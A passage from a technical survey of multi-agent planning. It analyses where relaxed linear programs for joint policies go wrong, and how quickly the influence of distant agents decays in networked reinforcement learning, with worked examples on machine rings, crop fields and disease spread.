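The same example contradicts the theorem's claim about rules. Suppose each agent's rule is to differ from both neighbours at the next step. In the program's solution, every agent keeps its rule with probability 1. But at least one adjacent pair always matches, which breaks the rule for both agents in the pair, so at most three of the five agents can keep their rules at once. No joint policy can therefore give every agent a probability above 0.6. For a requirement of $\lambda=0.9$, the problem has no solution, but the program still returns policies.

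This problem is well known in research on probabilistic networks, where *Alternating Directions Dual Decomposition* (2012) uses the term pseudo-marginals for tables that agree wherever they overlap, whether or not they come from a joint distribution. *Efficiently Searching for Frustrated Cycles in MAP Inference* (Sontag, Choe and Li, 2012) gives the smallest example, a triangle whose best total is 2 although tables for its three pairs allow 3. With three-agent neighbourhoods, one table covers the whole triangle, so the smallest odd ring on which the program gets the wrong total for this reward has five agents.

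### Two officers and one intersection

The later method, in which each agent acts only on its own state, has a further gap because no flow constraint applies to the large table that the program uses to check an agent's rule. That table only has to agree with the agent's own small table and with neighbouring large tables, so the joint probabilities can take any values compatible with each agent's separate behaviour.

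Suppose two neighbouring officers each toss an independent coin to decide whether to be at the same critical intersection, so each is there half of the time. At least one of them is there with probability $1-0.5^2=0.75$. The program may instead assume that the first officer is there exactly when the second is away, which also puts each officer there half of the time, and compute a probability of 1.

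If both officers toss new coins at every step, they keep the patrol rule for its full 23 steps with probability 0.77, but the program can again count this probability as 1 and accept the policies for $\lambda=0.9$. The gap is larger for rules that need several agents at once. If three robots are each independently in a green area half of the time, all three are there at once with probability 0.125, but the program can count this probability as 0.5.

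A lemma by Cubuktepe and colleagues shows that the agreement constraints always have a solution. The proof constructs one by multiplying the agents' separate probabilities, which gives the correct table when the agents act independently. But the constraints also allow other tables, and the program can choose one that makes the rule look easier to keep.

Requiring the product would remove the error, but the program would no longer be linear. Petrik and Zilberstein (2014), in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, study two agents that move independently, cannot see each other and share a reward, such as two Mars rovers whose experiments overlap. The expected shared reward is

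$$\sum_{u}\sum_{v}x_u\,R_{uv}\,y_v$$

where $u$ runs over the first agent's state-action pairs and $v$ over the second's, $R_{uv}$ is the shared reward for the combination, and $x$ and $y$ are the two agents' occupancy measures. It is linear in either one when the other is fixed, but not in both together, and it can have many local maxima. Solving such bilinear programs is NP-complete in general. Petrik and Zilberstein's method also works for larger teams with pairwise rewards if the agents can be split into two sides with every reward linking one side to the other. A ring of five can't be split that way.

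The patrol problem has a good solution, in which one officer stays at the intersection and the other stays away. But the linear program gives this plan and the coin tosses the same score, so it does not favour either.

### Tables on a tree

Tables that agree pairwise on the agents they share always come from some joint distribution if and only if the groups they cover form an acyclic hypergraph. This means that the groups can be arranged in a tree, called a junction tree, so that whenever two groups share an agent, every group on the path between them also contains it. Vorob'ev proved this result for probability distributions in 1962, and *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) generalises it.

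For the five agents, the groups {1,2,3}, {1,3,4} and {1,4,5} form a junction tree. If the tables $q$ agree on the shared pairs {1,3} and {1,4}, one can write down the joint distribution directly:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_5)=\frac{q(a_1,a_2,a_3)\;q(a_1,a_3,a_4)\;q(a_1,a_4,a_5)}{q(a_1,a_3)\;q(a_1,a_4)}$$

where terms with a zero denominator count as zero. The false total of 5 is now impossible. If all pairs differed, the first table would make agents 1 and 3 choose the same value. The second would then make agents 1 and 4 differ, while the third would require them to match. The linear program finds the true maximum of 4.

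The largest group in the best junction tree has one more member than the treewidth, so the table sizes depend on the shape of the whole graph. The ring of 30 machines needs 28 groups of three, each with a table of 64 entries per step. This makes 1,792 entries per step, compared with 480 for the neighbourhood tables. If 100 crop fields form a 10 by 10 grid, some group must contain at least 11 fields, and its table has at least $6^{11}\approx363$ million entries per step and automaton state.

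Sontag and colleagues offer a compromise between neighbourhood tables and a full junction tree. They start with small tables, look for the cycle whose tables contradict each other most, add groups of three that cover this cycle, and solve again. The search takes nearly linear time, and the method found exact optima for problems in relational classification and stereo vision. A planner could use the same idea to enlarge only the neighbourhoods where the contradictions matter.

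If the agents' links form a tree, the neighbourhoods already satisfy the condition. For example, agent 5 appears only in its own table and its direct neighbours' tables, and the tree connects those tables to its own.

### A joint behaviour that no policy produces

A junction tree guarantees that the tables for one step come from a single joint distribution, but that distribution may still be inconsistent with the transition probabilities. Suppose four agents stand in a line. The first and last each toss a fair coin, then the two in the middle each choose heads or tails. Every adjacent pair that matches earns 1.

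In the neighbourhood tables, agents 1, 2 and 3 can always show the same side, and so can agents 2, 3 and 4. These tables agree and the graph is a tree, so a joint distribution exists in which all four show heads or all four show tails. The program returns 3. But this distribution makes two independent coins always match. The coins actually differ half the time, and at least one pair then fails to match, so the best possible average is 2.5. No neighbourhood contains both coins, so no constraint rules out the false correlation.

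The factored linear program from the work of Guestrin and colleagues has the same limitation, which is easiest to see in its dual. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value, in which constraints become unknowns and unknowns become constraints. The approximate linear program has one constraint per joint state $x$ and joint action $a$, so its dual has one unknown $\phi(x,a)$ for each. This is the discounted number of times the system is in $x$ and takes $a$:

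$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{x,a}\phi(x,a)R(x,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{x,a}\phi(x,a)\big[h_j(x)-\gamma g_j(x,a)\big]=\alpha_j\ \text{ for each } j,\qquad \phi\ge0$$

This program has one flow equation for every basis function $h_j$, whereas an exact program would have one for every joint state. If $h_5$ indicates that machine 5 works, its equation balances the expected number of steps in which machine 5 works against the expected number of times it enters or stays in that state. Every policy's occupancy satisfies all these equations, but so do some values of $\phi$ that no policy produces. The maximum is therefore at least the value of the best policy, averaged over the starting states.

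The dual of the factored version stores $\phi$ as tables over small groups. Variable elimination produces these groups, which form a junction tree, so if the tables agree, a joint $\phi$ consistent with them is guaranteed to exist. The failure in the ring of five therefore cannot occur in this program, but false correlations like the one between the two coins still can.

In the ring of three machines with one indicator per machine and a uniformly random start, the optimal $\phi$ puts 18.62 of the 20 discounted steps in the state where all three machines work and the other 1.38 in the state where all three have failed and their agents reboot them. Its total reward is $3\times18.62\approx55.85$, above the true optimum of 53.44, because the machines always fail together and a failed machine never has a working successor to damage. Each machine on its own behaves correctly, failing with probability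 0.05 when it works. But this solution has all three working machines fail in the same step with probability 0.05, when the true probability is $0.05^3$, or about one in 8,000.

Indicators for adjacent pairs rule this solution out. When all the machines work, the probability that two neighbours both work at the next step is $0.95^2=0.9025$, but the false solution requires it to be 0.95. This explains why adding pairs to the basis reduced the largest error from 2.60 to 0.02.

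Guestrin and Gordon show how separate planners can solve this program together. In their example, the first planner controls a variable $x$ and loses 3 in reward on each step when $x=1$. The second can earn 10 per step, but only if $x$ was 1 on the step before. When they plan alone, the first always sets $x$ to 0, while the second assumes that it is 1. A small linear program detects this disagreement and transfers 9 in reward per step from the second planner to the first when $x=1$. Both planners then choose $x=1$, and their value functions add up to the true optimum.

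The prices play the same role as the multipliers in ADMM, but this method provably solves the approximate linear program in a finite number of rounds. Guestrin and Gordon point out that the solution may not be an optimal plan. It is optimal in their example because the exact value function is a sum of two one-variable functions.

The linear program of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues takes less computation than the junction-tree approach but can be looser. Its tables grow exponentially only with the number of variables that directly influence one variable, not with the width of the whole network. Because the tables only have to agree where they overlap, the program can make the errors shown in both the ring-of-five and two-coin examples.

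### Checking the result by simulation

The neighbourhood program is guaranteed to be exact if the agents split into separate groups and each neighbourhood is a whole group. It is also exact for a single joint decision from a known state if the neighbourhoods form a junction tree and the agents can draw their choices together. Over several steps, even independent transitions and a tree don't guarantee exactness, as the two-coin example shows. The program may still give the right answer in other cases, but its constraints don't guarantee it.

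Simulation can test the policies without any joint table. The simulator starts from the initial state and draws every agent's action and next state from its small tables. One run of 100 fields over 30 years takes about 3,000 draws for the next states. Averaging over many runs gives the policies' actual reward and how often each agent keeps its rule. In the first method, each table specifies actions for a whole neighbourhood, so up to five tables can specify an action for the same field, and the simulator needs a way to decide which action the agent takes. The simplest choice is for every agent to follow its own table, which gives the total of 2.5 in the ring of five.

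If the program's value is a valid upper bound, policies that meet the rules lose at most the difference between that bound and what they earn, so they are optimal if the two are equal. In the ring of five, the alternating choices 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 earn 4 against a bound of 5, so this bound doesn't rule out a better plan. The junction tree lowers the bound to 4, which proves that these choices are optimal.

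Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested their policies this way on 60 problems from a planning competition, with 30 simulated runs of 40 steps per problem. Their linear program generally did well, although its value is only a bound. Thirty runs can be enough to compare average rewards but are too few to check a rule that must hold with probability 0.9, because the standard error of the estimate is about 0.055. With 10,000 runs, it falls to 0.003. Cubuktepe and colleagues ran their 50 search robots in a physics simulator and describe which areas the robots visited, but do not report how often the robots satisfied the rule.

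## How far away must other agents be before they can be ignored?

Small neighbourhood tables leave out agents that can affect the outcome only after a few steps. Larger neighbourhoods capture more of this influence but need much larger tables, so choosing the size requires knowing how much influence remains outside. An agent's $k$-hop neighbourhood contains every agent whose influence can reach it over at most $k$ edges. In the one-way ring, this is a machine and its $k$ predecessors.

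### One hop per step

Suppose every agent acts only on its own state. Influence then still moves only one machine per step around the ring. If two joint states agree on machine 30 and its $k$ predecessors, machine 30 therefore behaves identically in both for $k$ steps, and its rewards can differ only from step $k+1$ on. If each agent's reward lies between 0 and $\bar r$, the difference in agent $i$'s value is at most

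$$|V_i(x)-V_i(\tilde x)|\ \le\ \sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\bar r\ =\ \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{k+1}$$

The largest possible value is $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound limits the error to a fraction $\gamma^{k+1}$ of it. At a discount factor of 0.95, guaranteeing an error of at most 5 percent requires $k=58$, which covers an entire 50-agent ring. At 0.99, it requires $k=298$.

How fast influence spreads depends on what the agents observe and affect. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) extends the bound to agents that choose actions based on their neighbours' states as well as their own, although a difference in a distant agent's state can then affect an agent's action, and so its reward, one step sooner. If the transition tables also depend on neighbours' actions, influence can travel two hops per step, and the 58 hops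 become 116.

No smaller bound holds for all systems. For example, in a line of machines, the first might never change while every other machine copies its predecessor's current state. If two joint states agree on machine $i$ and its $k$ predecessors, but all earlier machines work in one and have failed in the other, machine $i$ earns different rewards at every step from $k+1$ on, and the difference in value equals the bound.

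The ring of machines is far from this extreme. Suppose each agent reboots its machine exactly when it has failed, and compare the state where all machines work with the state where only machine 1 has failed. The failure lowers machine 2's chance of working one step later by 0.475, machine 3's chance two steps later by 0.214, and machine 4's chance three steps later by 0.097. The effect falls by more than half per hop, while the general bound falls by only 5 percent per hop because it does not depend on how strongly machines affect each other.

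### The exponential decay property

Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, gave a name to the pattern that planners hope for. Let $Q_i(x,a)$ be the expected discounted total of agent $i$'s own rewards if the team starts in joint state $x$, takes joint action $a$ and then follows a given local policy. The $(c,\rho)$ exponential decay property holds if, for every agent, every $k$ and every local policy in the class,

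$$|Q_i(x,a)-Q_i(\tilde x,\tilde a)|\ \le\ c\,\rho^{k+1}$$

whenever the two state-action pairs agree within $k$ hops of agent $i$. The basic bound is the case $c=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho=\gamma$. *Causality Meets Locality* (2025) still uses this case as its general guarantee for discounted problems. *Dimension-Free Rates for Natural Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the same property for the value function.

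The property lets a planner replace $Q_i$ with a truncated function that covers only the $k$-hop neighbourhood. For each combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood, the truncated function can be any weighted average of the true values over the states and actions outside it. These values all lie within $c\rho^{k+1}$ of one another, so their average is also that close to each. To improve its policy, an agent needs only the truncated functions of agents within $k$ hops, because the others do not depend on its action. Actor-critic methods, which learn a policy and an estimate of its value together, rely on this.

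### Measuring the strength of influence

Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, found a condition that gives a smaller $\rho$. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a neighbour $j\ne i$, the influence coefficient is

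$$C_{ij}=\max\ \mathrm{TV}\big(P_i(\cdot\mid x_j,x_{\text{rest}},a_i),\,P_i(\cdot\mid x_j',x_{\text{rest}},a_i)\big)$$

where the maximum is over all values of $x_j$, $x_j'$, the other neighbours' states and the action. It is the most that a change in agent $j$'s state alone can shift the distribution of agent $i$'s next state. The coefficient $C_{ii}$ allows agent $i$'s own state and action to change together, and agents outside the neighbourhood have coefficient 0. If every row of this matrix sums to at most $\rho<1$, influence decays. Such row-sum conditions bear the name of the mathematician Roland Dobrushin, who used them in the 1960s to study random fields.

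To see why, run two copies of the system from two joint states that agree within $k$ hops of agent $i$, and link their random draws so that the copies agree as often as possible. Let $d_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ differs between the copies at step $t$. Then

$$d_i(t+1)\ \le\ \sum_j C_{ij}\,d_j(t)$$

The probabilities start at no more than 1, so after $t$ steps they are at most $\rho^t$. For agent $i$ itself, the probability stays at 0 until step $k+1$. The difference in value is therefore at most

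$$\bar r\sum_{t=k+1}^{\infty}(\gamma\rho)^t=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma\rho}\,(\gamma\rho)^{k+1}$$

The same argument works without discounting, for systems judged by their long-run average reward. However, Qu and colleagues show that these problems can encode NP-hard problems such as graph colouring, so the decay property can fail. Researchers still use the condition in this setting, for example in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026).

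For a ring of three machines whose agents reboot exactly when their machines have failed, the matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.525&0&0.475\\0.475&0.525&0\\0&0.475&0.525\end{pmatrix}$$

The 0.475 is the effect of a failed predecessor. The 0.525 compares a failed machine, which its agent reboots and which then certainly works, with a working machine whose predecessor has failed, which survives with probability 0.475. The coefficients depend on the policy:

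| Policy in the ring | Own influence | Predecessor's influence | Row sum | Hops for a 5 percent error at $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any local policy, worst case | 0.976 | 0.475 | 1.451 | 58 |
| reboot exactly when failed | 0.525 | 0.475 | 1 | 58 |
| reboot at random half the time | 0.451 | 0.238 | 0.689 | 2 |

The condition of Qu and colleagues must hold for all local policies, so it uses the first row, and the ring does not satisfy it. The second row only reproduces the basic bound of 58 hops. A finer count, which allows for influence that stays at a machine for a step, lowers this to 28 hops.

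The row-sum condition is demanding because it counts an agent's influence on itself. An agent that has good control over its own next state, or whose state changes slowly, has an own coefficient close to 1, so the condition holds only if its neighbours' coefficients are very small. In the crop-field problem, a healthy field and a heavily infected one cannot be in the same condition a year later if both stay under cultivation, so the own coefficient is 1. With a spread parameter of 0.2, the four neighbours add another 0.72.

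### Trees

On a tree where influence runs only from parent to child, a different condition allows agents whose states persist. *Exploiting Fast Decaying and Locality in Multi-Agent MDP with Tree Dependence Structure* (Qu and Li, 2019) studies agents with two states and two actions that aim to maximize long-run average reward. Each agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on its parent's state. An agent that chooses its action from its own state alone has four deterministic policies, so a team of $n$ agents has $4^n$ joint policies.

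The method approximates each agent's average reward with a small model of the agent and its $k$ nearest ancestors. The model replaces the furthest ancestor's state with a fair coin toss at every step, so agents above it have no effect. Each approximate reward then depends on the policies of only $k+1$ agents. Variable elimination from the leaves to the root, choosing whole policies instead of single actions, finds the combination that maximizes the sum of these rewards. For a fixed $k$, the running time grows linearly with the number of agents, but each additional hop multiplies it by about 32.

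Qu and Li prove that if the parent's effect does not depend on the agent's own state, the error shrinks by a factor $\rho$ per hop, where $\rho$ is the parent's effect divided by one minus the effect of the agent's own state. For example, if the agent's own state changes its chance of working at the next step by 0.9 and the parent's state changes it by 0.05, then $\rho = 0.05/(1-0.9) = 0.5$. This agent's row sum is at least 0.95. The machines in the ring violate the assumption, because without a reboot a failed predecessor lowers a working machine's chance of working at the next step by 0.475, but a failed machine's by only 0.024.

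They tested the method on a tree of nine agents with random probabilities and rewards:

| Method | Average reward | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| all 262,144 local policies | 4.2578 | 1,804.9 |
| $k=1$ | 4.2123 | 0.6 |
| $k=2$ | 4.2563 | 0.3 |
| $k=3$ | 4.2578 | 1.6 |
| $k=7$ | 4.2578 | 47.3 |

In this single random example, a three-hop neighbourhood was enough to find the exact optimum among local policies. Qu and Li also drew 50 random lines of ten agents, which did not satisfy the assumption, and found that the error still decayed exponentially. Qu and colleagues likewise found decay in most of their randomly generated problems. Random problems are biased towards decay, however, because two probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by only a third on average. Strong chains of influence like the copying line therefore almost never appear.

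### Conditions that depend on the policy

The worst-case coefficients overstate influence if the policy never takes the worst-case actions. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, therefore bound the influence matrix $C^\pi$ of one particular policy $\pi$:

$$C^\pi\ \le\ H^\pi=E^s+E^a\,\Pi(\pi)$$

$E^s$ measures how much changing the state shifts the next states when the actions are fixed, $E^a$ measures the effect of changing an action, and $\Pi(\pi)$ measures how strongly each agent's choice reacts to each state. In their example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action. The worst-case coefficient is 1, but if agent 1's action probabilities change by at most 0.1 when its state changes, its state influences agent 2 by at most 0.1.

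An algorithm can control $\Pi(\pi)$ through the temperature of a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{g/\tau}$, where $g$ is the action's score and $\tau$ the temperature. If another agent's state can change the scores by at most $L$, the reaction is at most $L/(2\tau)$. A higher temperature makes influence more local but choices more random, which moves the policy away from the one with the highest reward. The same trade-off appears in the ring, where random reboots lower the row sum to 0.689 but waste half the earnings of working machines.

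For the ring, though, the split gives a very loose bound on the matrix. $E^s$ uses the worst action in each case, so its row sums alone are 1.38, and the test fails even for agents that reboot at random.

Chakraborty and colleagues also replace the row sum with the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, which is never larger than the largest row sum. Their example is

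$$H^\pi=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0.6&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The two-agent influence matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$ fails the row-sum condition because its second row sums to 1.2. Both eigenvalues are 0.6, however, and influence dies out because agent 2 never affects agent 1. Chakraborty and colleagues put the truncation error below 0.01 at a radius of 10, but this counts only the factor $0.6^{11}$. With the constants included, their bound is 0.12 at that radius and doesn't fall below 0.01 until a radius of 16. In discounted problems, influence shrinks with each hop by the spectral radius times the discount factor. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a spectral radius of 0.5, they estimate that about 7 hops are enough for an error of 1 percent, whereas discounting alone would require 458.

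In large systems, the spectral test does not ensure that influence shrinks with distance. If the example is extended to a line of agents, each with a coefficient of 0.6 for itself and 0.6 for its predecessor, the spectral radius is 0.6 at any length. But the bound on the first agent's total influence on the agent $d$ hops away is $2.5\times1.5^d$, which grows with distance. In the copying line, if the first machine's next state does not depend on anything, the spectral radius is 0, although each state still travels the whole line at full strength. The test shows that influence eventually dies out over time in a system of fixed size, whereas the row-sum condition gives a decay rate per hop that holds for any number of agents.

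### Evaluating a local policy and finding a good one

The decay property concerns the value of a given local policy and does not guarantee that any local policy is good. Suppose machine 1 works or fails at random with equal probability at each step, and machine 2 works at the next step exactly when agent 2's choice of 0 or 1 matches machine 1's current state. If agent 2 sees only its own machine, that machine works half the time whatever the agent does, and a planner can calculate this exactly from a one-hop neighbourhood. If agent 2 also sees machine 1, it can match machine 1's state and keep its own machine working from the next step on.

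Comparing local policies with the best overall policy is harder because the best policy may depend on the whole joint state. If an agent reacts to another agent 40 hops away, influence travels those 40 hops in a single step, so the argument behind the basic bound no longer holds.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first bound on the gap in this setting. They add an entropy bonus to the reward, which pays agents for acting randomly, with weight $\tau$. Their proof considers policies in which an agent's reaction to another agent's state shrinks polynomially with distance. It shows that a step of policy improvement keeps a policy in this class, so the optimal policy belongs to it too. Ignoring all agents beyond $k$ hops then costs little:

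$$J^*-J_k\ \le\ \frac{\bar r\,(4-3\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)(4-5\gamma)}\cdot\frac{1}{(k+1)^{\mu}}$$

where $J^*$ is the value of the best policy and $J_k$ that of a suitable $k$-hop policy. The theorem needs a discount factor below 0.8, row sums of the worst-case influence matrix below 1/2, and a weight $\tau$ of at least

$$\tau_{\min}=6e\,\bar r\,A^2\,\frac{4-3\gamma}{4-5\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the largest number of actions of any agent. The exponent $\mu$ is the smaller of $\log_2(\tau/\tau_{\min})$ and $\log_2(1/(2\rho))$, where $\rho$ is the largest row sum.

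The theorem is of little use for maximising rewards because the weight it requires is so large. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.5, $\tau_{\min}$ is about $109\,\bar r$. The optimal policy for this objective chooses each action with a probability between 0.495 and 0.505, and agents that ignore the state and toss fair coins come within $0.01\,\bar r$ of its value. If row sums are at most 1/4, doubling the weight gives $\mu=1$ and a guaranteed gap of $3.3\,\bar r/(k+1)$. This guarantee is better than the one for coin tosses only beyond 700 hops.

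Zhang and colleagues think some lower limit on $\tau$ and some upper limit on the row sums are hard to avoid, because similar results in combinatorial optimisation need them too. They regard the limit of 0.8 on the discount factor as an artefact of the proof. In their simulations of a process spreading over a network, the method also performed well when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

Faizal, Ozdaglar and Wainwright prove in *Local Policies for Graph-Structured Markov Decision Processes* (ICML 2026) that the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of hops. Their model lets neighbours' actions as well as their states affect an agent's next state. Their condition uses a Dobrushin-type stability matrix to limit how influence spreads. To fall to 1 percent of its constant factor, a polynomial bound needs 99 hops for $\mu=1$ and 9 for $\mu=2$, while an exponential bound that halves with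 each hop needs 7.

The slower rate may come from the proof rather than the systems. Zhang and colleagues measure decay by multiplying each influence by a power of the distance, so their argument can show only polynomial decay. They note that the gap is known to shrink exponentially in linear systems with quadratic costs, and suggest that their setting may be harder because it is combinatorial. The newer theorem shows that exponential decay is possible with discrete states and actions, although it rests on different conditions.

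*On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* bounds the gap between local policies and the optimum using the number of agents $N$ rather than the number of hops. For sufficiently small discount factors, the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, so it tightens as the team grows.

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The ring has row sums of 1.451 and a discount factor of 0.95, so it does not meet the conditions of Zhang and colleagues, yet each agent can act optimally by looking only at its own machine.

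### The price of each hop

The number of agents in a neighbourhood depends on the shape of the graph. A one-way ring adds one machine per hop, while on a square grid the $k$-hop neighbourhood has $2k^2+2k+1$ agents. For agents with three states and two actions each, like the crop fields, the tables grow as follows:

| Hops | Agents in the grid neighbourhood | Joint states | Joint states and actions |
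|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 243 | 7,776 |
| 2 | 13 | 1.6 million | 13 billion |
| 3 | 25 | 847 billion | $2.8\times10^{19}$ |

A table over states alone is easy to store for two hops but impractical for three. A truncated $Q$-function also depends on the actions, so its table is already very large at two hops.

Two hops are enough for a 5 percent error at a discount factor of 0.95 only if the row sums are at most 0.72. If an agent's influence on itself is 0.4, each of its four grid neighbours can have an influence of at most 0.08. For comparison, a failed predecessor in the ring has an influence of 0.475.

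## What if agents have many neighbours, or neighbours that change?

If a hub has many neighbours, the tables become very large at the first hop. With 20 two-state neighbours, ordinary backprojection and variable elimination list about a million combinations, even if a short rule such as a noisy-or describes the hub's probabilities.

### Counting neighbours instead of naming them

In many systems it matters how many neighbours have failed but not which ones. Robbel, Oliehoek and Kochenderfer (2015), in *Exploiting Anonymity in Approximate Linear Programming*, call this anonymous influence. Their main example is a disease that spreads over a network. A healthy node with $m$ infected neighbours becomes infected at the next step with probability $1-0.4^m$, so a table of these probabilities for a node with 20 neighbours needs 21 entries, one for each value of $m$.

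A short table helps only if it stays short during planning. Suppose a planner has to maximise $f(m)+\sum_j g_j(x_j)$ over the states of 20 neighbours, where $m$ is the number of infected ones and each $g_j$ depends on neighbour $j$ alone. Eliminating neighbour 1 gives

$$e(v)=\max\big[f(v)+g_1(\text{healthy}),\ f(v+1)+g_1(\text{infected})\big]$$

where $v$ counts the infected nodes among the other 19. This table has 20 entries, the next has 19, and so on down to one, which makes 210 in total. Ordinary elimination would create about a million. The neighbours can differ in every other way, since each has its own $g_j$, as long as they all affect the hub equally.

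If neighbours 1 and 2 also affect each other directly, the new table has to store neighbour 2's state alongside the count. Robbel and colleagues call such a table a mixed-mode function. In one of their examples, a function covers two nodes and the six parents of each, with no shared parents. The full table has $2^{14}=16{,}384$ entries, and the mixed one has $2\times2\times7\times7=196$.

When groups of neighbours overlap, a table indexed by their counts can contain impossible entries. If one count covers neighbours A and B and another covers A and C, the counts can't be two and zero, because A is in both groups. Splitting the groups into separate pieces removes such entries but can make the table larger, from 180 to 288 entries in one of the paper's examples. Robbel and colleagues prove that the split is unnecessary, because elimination computes every possible entry from possible entries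 only.

Backprojection also preserves the counts, since it only adds and multiplies, so the factored linear program shrinks but its solution stays the same. The program's size still grows exponentially with the number of separate states and counts in the largest table, so some dense networks are still too large to solve. Counting also requires the transmission rates to be equal or to fall into a few classes. With ten strong and ten weak neighbours, two counts and 121 entries are enough, but 20 different rates generally require about a million entries again.

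Robbel and colleagues first tested the method on ten random networks of 30 nodes with up to ten links each. The test did not include disease control and measured only how fast the program could compute a value function. Solving all ten programs took 1,860 seconds without counts and 104 seconds with them, with speed-ups of 3 to 46 times on individual networks. On a network with up to 20 links per node, the ordinary method failed. With counts, the planner generated 5.8 million constraints in about two minutes, but Robbel and colleagues do not report how long the program took to solve.

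In the second test, 25 agents could each vaccinate one node of a 50-node network with up to 15 links per node. This gave $2^{50}$ joint states and $2^{25}$ joint actions. An infected node cost 50 per step, a vaccination cost 1, and a vaccinated node was always healthy at the next step. In simulated runs of 200 steps, the linear program's policy clearly beat both random vaccination and a rule that vaccinates a node only after it is infected.

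Those are weak baselines. One infected neighbour already means a 0.6 risk of infection, so a vaccination that costs 1 avoids an expected cost of about 30 at the next step. If a node and all its neighbours are healthy, vaccinating it achieves nothing. An optimal agent therefore vaccinates exactly when its node or one of its neighbours is infected, a rule that can be found without a linear program. The experiment is good evidence that counts make programs of this size solvable, but it does not show how much planning helps on problems where the optimal policy is harder to find.

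### Treating neighbours as independent

Counting is exact, but mean-field methods save more by ignoring correlations between agents. Peyrard and Sabbadin introduced one for planning in 2006 and developed it further with Forsell in 2012. In their graph-based MDP, a node's next state depends on its own action and its neighbours' current states, as in the ring of machines. Their policy iteration algorithm stores one probability distribution per node and treats the nodes' states as independent. Cros, Peyrard and Sabbadin published a Matlab toolbox for such models, aimed at ecology and agriculture.

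Suppose a healthy node has two neighbours that are either both infected or both healthy, with equal probability. Under the disease model above, its true risk of infection is $0.5\times0.84=0.42$. A mean-field planner treats the neighbours as independent, each infected with probability 0.5, and computes $1-0.7^2=0.51$. Infections tend to cluster because neighbours infect each other, so a mean-field planner will usually overestimate how fast a disease spreads.

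Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Variational Planning for Graph-based MDPs*, keep some of the correlations. They approximate the value function by a product of local functions, where Guestrin and colleagues use a sum, and improve the approximation with belief propagation, a message-passing method similar to max-plus. The computation is exponential only in the size of the clusters of nodes that the method treats jointly. Their method found better policies than existing approximate methods, but Robbel and colleagues note that the tests covered only 20-node graphs with three links per node and a restricted class of chains.

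A third approach starts by treating agents as independent, then adds corrections for their interactions. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) does this by assuming that each neighbour's influence is weak, and its computation grows linearly with the number of agents. When the cost depended on several agents jointly, the method performed well, while mean-field policy iteration and approximate linear programming came close to random guessing. The comparison with the exact optimum used a 2 by 3 grid of six agents, so it gives little evidence of accuracy on large networks.

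### When the average hides the neighbourhood

Mean-field control goes further and describes an entire population by the fraction of agents in each state. As the number of agents grows, this description becomes exact if all agents are alike and each one interacts with all the others. Schmidt and Cui (2026), in *Mean-Field Control on Sparse Graphs*, explain why it fails when agents have few neighbours. If a tenth of all nodes are infected and each node has four neighbours, using the population average gives every healthy node a risk of about 0.22. But a healthy node has no risk if all its neighbours are healthy, and a risk of 0.84 if two are infected. These differences in risk do not average out as the network grows, because each node still has only four neighbours.

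To address this, their planner tracks the fraction of agents whose neighbourhood has each pattern of links and states. If every agent is linked to every other, this reduces to the classical average. They prove that, with $T-t$ steps left, the best achievable value depends only on the distribution of $(T-t)$-hop neighbourhoods, because influence travels one hop per step.

The theorem makes the same claim about the optimal policy. This claim holds if each agent acts on its one-hop neighbourhood, the case that the paper uses to introduce the model. It can fail if agents may observe agents further away, because the optimal policy can then depend on states more than $T-t$ hops away. Take four agents in a line with two steps left. Agent 1 chooses its own next state, agent 3 copies agent 4's current state, and agent 2 earns 1 at the last step if agents 1 and 3 match. Agent 1 should choose agent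 4's current state, which is three hops away.

On a grid, an agent and its neighbours within two hops can form more than a million patterns of three-valued states, and the planner's state is a probability distribution over all of them. Schmidt and Cui therefore train a graph neural network, which passes messages along the links to summarise each neighbourhood. They also prove that the loss from looking only $k$ hops away is at most of order $\lambda^k$, where $\lambda$ depends on the largest number of links at any node and on how strongly neighbours affect transitions. Hubs, the nodes with many links, so weaken this guarantee, just as they raise the row sums of an influence matrix.

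One of Schmidt and Cui's experiments has 20 separate triangles of nodes and five initial infections, which are either concentrated in a few triangles or scattered over many. The team pays a penalty if too many triangles end up with several infected nodes, so it should contain scattered infections but leave concentrated ones alone. The rival method receives only population totals and each node's number of links. These are identical in the two cases, so it has to treat them the same way, whereas the graph network learned to tell them apart. Schmidt and Cui designed this test so that methods based on averages would fail, and they describe the rival as already very effective in many settings with millions of nodes. In a second test, on a grid, their method also had lower losses than the rival because it vaccinated more selectively.

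A standard message-passing graph network cannot distinguish two separate triangles from a ring of six nodes if all the nodes are in the same state, because every node receives two identical messages in every round.

### Agents that barely affect each other

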